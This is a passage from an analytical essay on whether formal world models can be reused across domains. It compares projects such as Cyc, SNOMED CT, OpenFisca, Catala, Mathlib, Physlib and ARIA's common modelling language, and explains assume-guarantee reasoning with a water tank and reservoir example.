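A formal world model that loses money in its first domain could still be worth building if it makes a model of the next domain cheaper to build. Suppose a model of each domain costs £40 million to build from scratch and brings in £30 million. The first model then loses £10 million. If engineers can reuse a quarter of it in the second domain, the second model costs £30 million and breaks even. If they can reuse half, the second model makes a £10 million profit, which covers the first model's loss. If they can reuse less than a quarter, every later model loses money too.

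Nobody has built enough formal world models to measure that fraction across domains. Railway engineers have reused their models, but mostly for other railway projects. Large projects that set out to write whole bodies of knowledge in logic or code provide better evidence, because several have run long enough to show whether people would use them.

### Cyc and common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Cyc is the nearest thing yet to a general formal model of the everyday world. His staff wrote rules by hand in a logical language, and a program chained them together to reach conclusions. Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken about 100 person-years of work and produced roughly a million axioms about 100,000 concepts.

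A consortium of large American companies paid for the first decade of Cyc, hoping to keep up with Japanese computer research. Lenat then moved the project into a company, Cycorp. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes the company as selling services mainly to pay for the knowledge base. The American military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of its funding before 2010.

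In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 2017 the project had taken 2,000 person-years, in line with his higher estimate, but Cyc had about 24 million rules and still hadn't reached its goal. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start learning from books by itself once it knew enough. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed because Cyc never began to learn this way. Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy, which left outsiders without evidence of what the system could do.

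Cyc found paying clients. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider dealing in which Cyc used an organisational chart to identify two people who had once sat next to each other. It already had the rule that people who sit together know each other, so the general model was useful in a new domain. Yet for each client, Cycorp's staff first had to interview experts and read the client's documents. The general rules may have saved some of that work, but Cycorp has published nothing that would let an outsider tell how much.

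Cyc would have made a poor world model for a gate. Most of its rules hold only by default, so the system may infer that a bird can fly and retract this when told that the bird is a penguin. A certificate for the water tank can't depend on a premise that demand is normally below 3. Cyc's builders also gave up on making all the rules consistent with one another. They divided the knowledge base into "microtheories", contexts with their own assumptions. Vampires can exist in the microtheory for Dracula but not in the one for ordinary life. Somebody has to write a rule specifying when a conclusion from one microtheory is valid in another.

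### SNOMED CT and national health systems

SNOMED CT, a much narrower project, has had far more users. It is a catalogue of more than 350,000 clinical concepts, many with logical definitions. The College of American Pathologists and Britain's National Health Service created it by merging their terminologies, and released it in 2002.

The definitions let software sort the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue defines viral pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a virus, defines infectious pneumonia as pneumonia caused by a microorganism, and lists viruses as microorganisms. The software then classifies every viral pneumonia as infectious. A hospital that searches its records for infectious pneumonia will also find patients whose doctors recorded only viral pneumonia. The designers kept the logic simple so that software could process the whole catalogue quickly.

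SNOMED CT gained its users through governments. In 2003 the United States paid about $32 million for a five-year licence that made it free to use throughout the country. In 2007 nine countries took over the rights through a new non-profit organisation, which now has about 50 members and is funded by their fees. From 2014, American software suppliers who wanted certification under a federal incentive scheme had to support SNOMED CT for lists of patients' problems. NHS England told general practices to adopt it from 2018 and other services to follow by 2020.

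These mandates succeeded where the Orange Book had failed. A supplier could comply by installing an existing catalogue with no licence fee, instead of spending years on a new kind of product. Governments also pay for much of health care, so they had more influence over suppliers than the Pentagon had over computer makers.

SNOMED CT is widely used, but many record systems treat it as a list of codes and don't use its logic. The logic can also give wrong results. In 2011 the computer scientist Alan Rector and two colleagues reported that the hierarchy classed some disorders of the foot as disorders of the pelvis, because the software drew valid inferences from bad definitions. SNOMED CT also makes no predictions. It can establish that penicillin is an antibiotic, but not what will happen to a patient who takes it. A formal model of a hospital could use its vocabulary, but somebody would have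 to add everything about causes and effects.

### OpenFisca and Catala

Tax and benefit law is already a set of rules, and governments have to calculate the results whether or not anyone formalises it. French government economists started OpenFisca in 2011 as an open-source program for these calculations. The French state used it for a website that told people which benefits they could claim, and National Assembly staff have used it to estimate the effects of budget amendments.

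Teams outside France then adopted OpenFisca, including civil servants in New Zealand, and the non-profit PolicyEngine built its British and American models on a modified version. These teams reused the engine, the software that handles households, dates and formulas. Each team had to write its own country's rules, because the French rules for housing benefit can't be used to calculate a New Zealander's entitlement. OpenFisca's developers check their formulas against worked examples rather than proving them correct.

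Catala, a programming language for law from the French research institute Inria, is closer to formal methods. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and write the code for each provision beside its text. Laws often state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, and Catala keeps this structure. Suppose a household gets €200 a month, except that students get €150 and families with children get €300. If the law does not say which exception takes priority, the program reports a conflict for a student with a child. An ordinary program would apply whichever exception its programmer put first.

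Catala's designers used a proof assistant to check a central step in translating legal rules written in the language into an ordinary program. The proof concerns only the translation, so it can't show that the lawyer and programmer understood the statute. *Experience report* (2023) describes their exercise in reproducing, in Catala, the software that calculates housing benefit at the French family-benefits agency, CNAF. Inria's documentation, *catala*, still describes Catala as a research project.

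*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the French tax administration had calculated income tax with its own language and compiler since 1990, but had lost many of the skills needed to maintain them. The program had about 80,000 lines in that language and 6,000 in C. Researchers worked out exactly what the language meant, built a new compiler called Mlang, and checked it against the administration's private tests. The administration then began moving its production system to Mlang. It became a user of a formalised language because it could barely maintain its old system, and that problem is more common than a lack of proofs.

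### Mathlib

Mathlib, a library of mathematics in the proof assistant Lean, is the largest of these projects that consists of checked proofs. Volunteers, many of them academics, have been building it since 2017. By September 2026 it had 137,019 definitions, 289,120 theorems and 772 contributors, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026). There is no cost figure comparable to Cyc's $200 million, because most of the work was unpaid or covered by university salaries.

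Mathlib's first users were its contributors, who needed its definitions to prove theorems. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult proof he was not entirely sure of. Volunteers completed the check in 2022, using Mathlib and adding to it.

Mathlib has one set of definitions, so someone working in analysis can use a theorem from algebra without translating it. Reviewers check that each contribution fits with what is already there and is general enough for others to use. If a contributor changes the definition of a continuous function, Lean rechecks everything that depends on it, and somebody has to repair whatever breaks before the change goes in.

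AI developers became major users of Mathlib years later. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), who introduce a similar library for computer science in *CSLib*, say Mathlib has played a critical role in training AI systems for mathematics. This is the best precedent for hoping that a formal model will find unexpected users. Cyc did not find such users, because language models learned much of their common sense from ordinary text. Mathlib may have done better because it was free and because Lean definitively accepts or rejects every proof, which gives developers the feedback they need for training.

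Volunteers are less likely to model a water network than to contribute to Mathlib. A mathematician can contribute to Mathlib from a laptop, and proving a theorem is often enjoyable, whereas someone modelling a water network needs meters, access to pipes and a year of readings. Even at Mathlib, contributions piled up faster than volunteers could review them, and an organisation called the Mathlib Initiative now pays people to help.

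### PhysLean, now Physlib

Lean's physics library applies this approach to physical theories. It began in 2024 as HepLean, a library for high-energy physics, and was renamed PhysLean as it grew to cover other fields. In February 2026, Tooby-Smith announced in *PhysLean moving again* (2026) that it would merge with a quantum-information library to form Physlib. The merged library covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory and string theory, among other subjects. Its compiled files came to 174 megabytes in June 2026, according to Lean's package registry (Reservoir, 2026), though file size is only a rough guide to how much physics it contains.

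Physlib has been useful to physicists. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a stability condition for one model in particle physics, and formalisation revealed that the condition missed some edge cases. *Physics as Code* (2026) describes work on another family of particle models, whose basic object, properties and supporting lemmas later contributors can extend.

Few outsiders have built on Physlib so far. Its Reservoir entry lists two packages that depend on it, one on algorithms and one that AI systems write under human direction. Krippendorf and colleagues say that physics is still of marginal interest to many industrial formalisation efforts, which concentrate on mathematics and checking code. They also say Physlib has no paid reviewers. Tooby-Smith started the library, so he has no reason to play down its use.

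Physics formalisation has already split into projects whose results can't be directly combined. *AxQM* (2026) lists three separate Lean libraries for quantum information. *Lean-QIT* (2026) describes one, which had passed 150,000 lines by July 2026. *Lean-Quantum* (2026) describes another, which represents quantum systems without choosing coordinates. The third joined Physlib. *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduces an unrelated library, also called PhysLib, with its own system of units. All of these libraries use Lean, but a physicist who wants to apply a theorem from one to an object from another must first prove that their definitions agree.

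In the discussion of the merger, Alex Meiburg, who ran the quantum-information library, said that small standalone projects had duplicated work and adopted poor or incompatible definitions. He thought Mathlib had succeeded because it was not modular. Another participant asked whether separate libraries, like Python's scientific tools, would be better. Both arrangements can work, but separate libraries have to agree on what they exchange.

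AI could make the splitting worse. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is good at proving a stated theorem but weaker at choosing definitions and organising a library, and that it often proves lemmas the library already has. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026 runs to 13 million lines, too many for a person to review. If AI makes it easy to write a model for one purpose, engineers may write a new one each time and never do the harder work of making one that others can use.

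A definite purpose can also help a library. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, say that their library began as a disconnected set of facts and became coherent once they aimed at one difficult theorem. Proving it required them to connect definitions they had written separately. This favours starting with a real problem over Lenat's approach of starting with a model of everything.

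### What brought the users

| Project | Began | Who paid at first | What brought users | How far it spread | Machine-checked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984 | A consortium of companies | Clients with their own projects | Cycorp's clients and some researchers | No |
| SNOMED CT | 2002 | A medical college and the NHS | Government licences and mandates | About 50 member countries | Automatic classification only |
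| OpenFisca | 2011 | The French state | Governments that had to calculate benefits | The engine spread, but each country wrote its own rules | No |
| Catala | About 2020 | Public research funds | Work with French agencies | Mostly research | For part of the translation |
| Mathlib | 2017 | Volunteers and universities | Enthusiasts, then AI | Mathematicians and AI developers | Yes |
| Physlib | 2024 | Volunteers and universities | Enthusiasts | A few related projects | Yes |

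Only Mathlib and Physlib attracted users mainly for their proofs. Hospitals wanted records that other hospitals could read, and governments wanted to calculate payments correctly. These cases give little reason to expect customers to buy a formal model for its guarantees, but they suggest that a model can win users by doing an ordinary job, with the guarantees as an extra.

The content of these projects spread best where its subject was the same everywhere. Prime numbers and broken femurs are the same in every country, but housing benefits differ. Water networks are a mixture, because pumps and pipes obey the same laws in every city while the network's layout and its customers' habits vary.

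Of the £40 million modelling cost, £15 million was for writing and proof and £25 million was for measurement, validation and review. This split can be used to estimate roughly how reuse would affect the cost of the next model. If a second city could reuse all of the writing and proof, its model would cost £25 million and earn £5 million on revenue of £30 million. Two such models would make up for the £10 million lost on the first. If the city could reuse only half, its model would cost £32.5 million and lose £2.5 million. Reuse would be harder for a power grid, because its model would have much less in common with the first.

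### Combining models through promises

Models of different domains need not share much content if they can work together. Engineers have a method for this called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove that each part of a system is safe as long as the neighbouring parts meet stated conditions.

Suppose a reservoir supplies the water tank from the earlier example. The tank runs on its fallback rule, which adds either 3 units or nothing in each step. Each side has an assumption and a promise:

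- the tank assumes that the reservoir can always deliver 3 units, and promises never to take more than 3 in a step;
- the reservoir assumes that the tank never takes more than 3 units in a step, and promises always to have 3 available.

The earlier proof covers the tank. For the reservoir, suppose it starts with at least 3 units, the river adds at least 3 in every step, and a spillway carries off any excess. Taking out 3 units then always leaves enough for the next step. Each system's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, so the two are safe together.

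The engineer who combines them only has to compare the promises. She doesn't need to see how the reservoir works, so its owner could keep its model private, as suppliers of railway signalling do. The owner could also replace the reservoir's controller without anyone having to prove the tank safe again. Checking each tank separately also greatly reduces the number of cases. Ten tanks with 11 whole-number levels each have 11¹⁰ combinations of levels, or about 26 billion, while ten separate checks cover only 110 levels.

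The proof goes one step at a time to avoid circular reasoning. Each side keeps its promise only if the other does, which is consistent with neither side keeping its promise, much as "neither builds" was an equilibrium in the game between the modeller and the gate builder. But the reservoir starts with enough water for the first step, and in each later step its promise depends only on what the tank has already taken. This reasoning would fail if each promise depended on the other at the same instant.

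Writing assumptions as conditions also keeps contradictions from spreading. Suppose one modeller adds to a shared library, as an axiom, that demand never exceeds 3, and another adds that it sometimes reaches 4. These axioms contradict each other, so the prover can derive anything, including that an empty tank is full. If each modeller instead writes "if demand never exceeds 3, then ..." or "if demand sometimes reaches 4, then ...", both theorems can stay in the library, and nobody can use both for the same tank. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend conditions over axioms in physics for this reason. Physlib can therefore hold results that start from different assumptions without anyone first having to settle on one foundation for all of physics.

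### Why the promises may not match

Two sound models can still be useless together if they describe time differently. Suppose the tank's model works in hours and the reservoir's in days. The reservoir's model guarantees 72 units a day, an average of 3 an hour. Its operator could meet that guarantee by making all the water available before noon. Even if the tank were full at noon, its 10 units would last little more than three hours at the highest demand. The tank's model needs a guarantee for each hour, which the reservoir's daily model can't express.

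Models may also treat uncertainty differently. The tank's proof assumes that the reservoir never fails. If the reservoir's model gives it at least a 99.9 per cent chance of working each day, whatever happened on earlier days, the chance of a full year without failure is only guaranteed to be at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent. Leaving this probability out of the tank's model would greatly overstate the reservoir's reliability.

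Combining cautious models can make the result too cautious. Omohundro gives a small example from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of exact numbers. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the simplest version of the method gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. Similarly, if ten towns each promise to take at most 3 units from a reservoir, its owner has to plan for 30. The towns may never take more than 20 between them, because their demand peaks at different times, but none of their separate models includes that fact. Finding a better joint bound requires somebody to study the towns as a group, which is some of the work that separate models were supposed to avoid.

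Connections between levels of detail can fail too, even in the layered engineering models that Omohundro defends. Programmers treat computer memory as a grid of bits that change only when a program writes to them. The physics of the chip justifies that model as long as nobody interferes with the physics. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until nearby bits flip, and an attacker can use the flipped bits to extract secret keys. A proof about the program relies on the memory model, which the attacker makes false by disturbing the hardware. Omohundro would extend the formal models to cover such weaknesses. He thinks the same could happen with a steel beam if somebody tampered with its manufacture, so a model of a bridge might need to connect with a model of the steelworks.

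Links between the physical and social worlds are harder still. In Dalrymple's example of a lockdown, the epidemic model might give the number of people at home, while the grid model requires the amount of electricity each district will use at 6 p.m. Comparing the models' guarantees will not convert one figure into the other. Somebody has to find out how much more electricity people use when they stay at home, and neither the health agency nor the grid operator may regard that as its job. Ten domains make 45 possible pairs. Many will have no important connection, but each one that matters may need its own study and someone to pay for it.

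### ARIA's common modelling language

ARIA is trying to remove the part of this problem caused by incompatible modelling languages. Engineers now describe continuous motion with differential equations, random events with Markov processes, and the movement of goods with Petri nets. Ammann argues in her 2026 thesis that choosing any one of these for the whole programme would limit what people could model.

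The common foundation she wants instead would have to represent both continuous quantities and discrete states, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It would also have to represent neural networks, since a gate may need to check a learned controller. ARIA's approach relies on category theory, the mathematics of how things connect and combine. Petri nets, circuit diagrams and hybrid automata can be treated as diagrams of objects with rules for joining them. If researchers prove that a rule for joining diagrams preserves a safety property, an engineer can use that result in any language built on the foundation.

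The planned product is an exact definition of these languages and of the operations that combine models, with theorems about when combining them is valid. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on one such problem, which uses assume-guarantee reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions. Engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling as a system settles, to prove that the system is stable. Combining these functions is difficult because two stable machines can become unstable when connected, for example if each overreacts to the other. A general method would be useful for power grids, where many separately designed controllers share the same wires.

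These are mathematical results, and ARIA has not yet shown that the language saves work on real models. In May 2026 Ammann still described the common foundation as something the programme aimed to deliver, and the thesis reports no case of models from two industries being used together. HASH's Petri nets are a practical result of the programme, but all their uses are in drug manufacturing and supply.

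A common language would help most with differences in notation and least with missing facts. Two companies that keep their records in SQL still can't merge their databases if one defines a customer as anyone who pays and the other as anyone who receives a delivery. Cyc's staff used a single language from early on and still needed separate microtheories. The Lean libraries for quantum information share a language and much of Mathlib, but they diverged within a few years. Mathlib stays together because reviewers reject contributions that don't fit. ARIA's language would probably need similar reviewers, who would have to know about pumps and epidemics as well as proofs.

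Ammann suggests that verifiers might check scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, for consistency instead of correctness. This would reveal when an epidemic model and an economic model assume different populations for the same city, but not when both assume the same wrong population.

ARIA could measure reuse directly and cheaply by asking two teams in different industries to use the language and record which definitions and proofs the second team took from the first, and how much work this saved. The second team should also record the time it spent changing them, since a definition that needs rewriting may save nothing.
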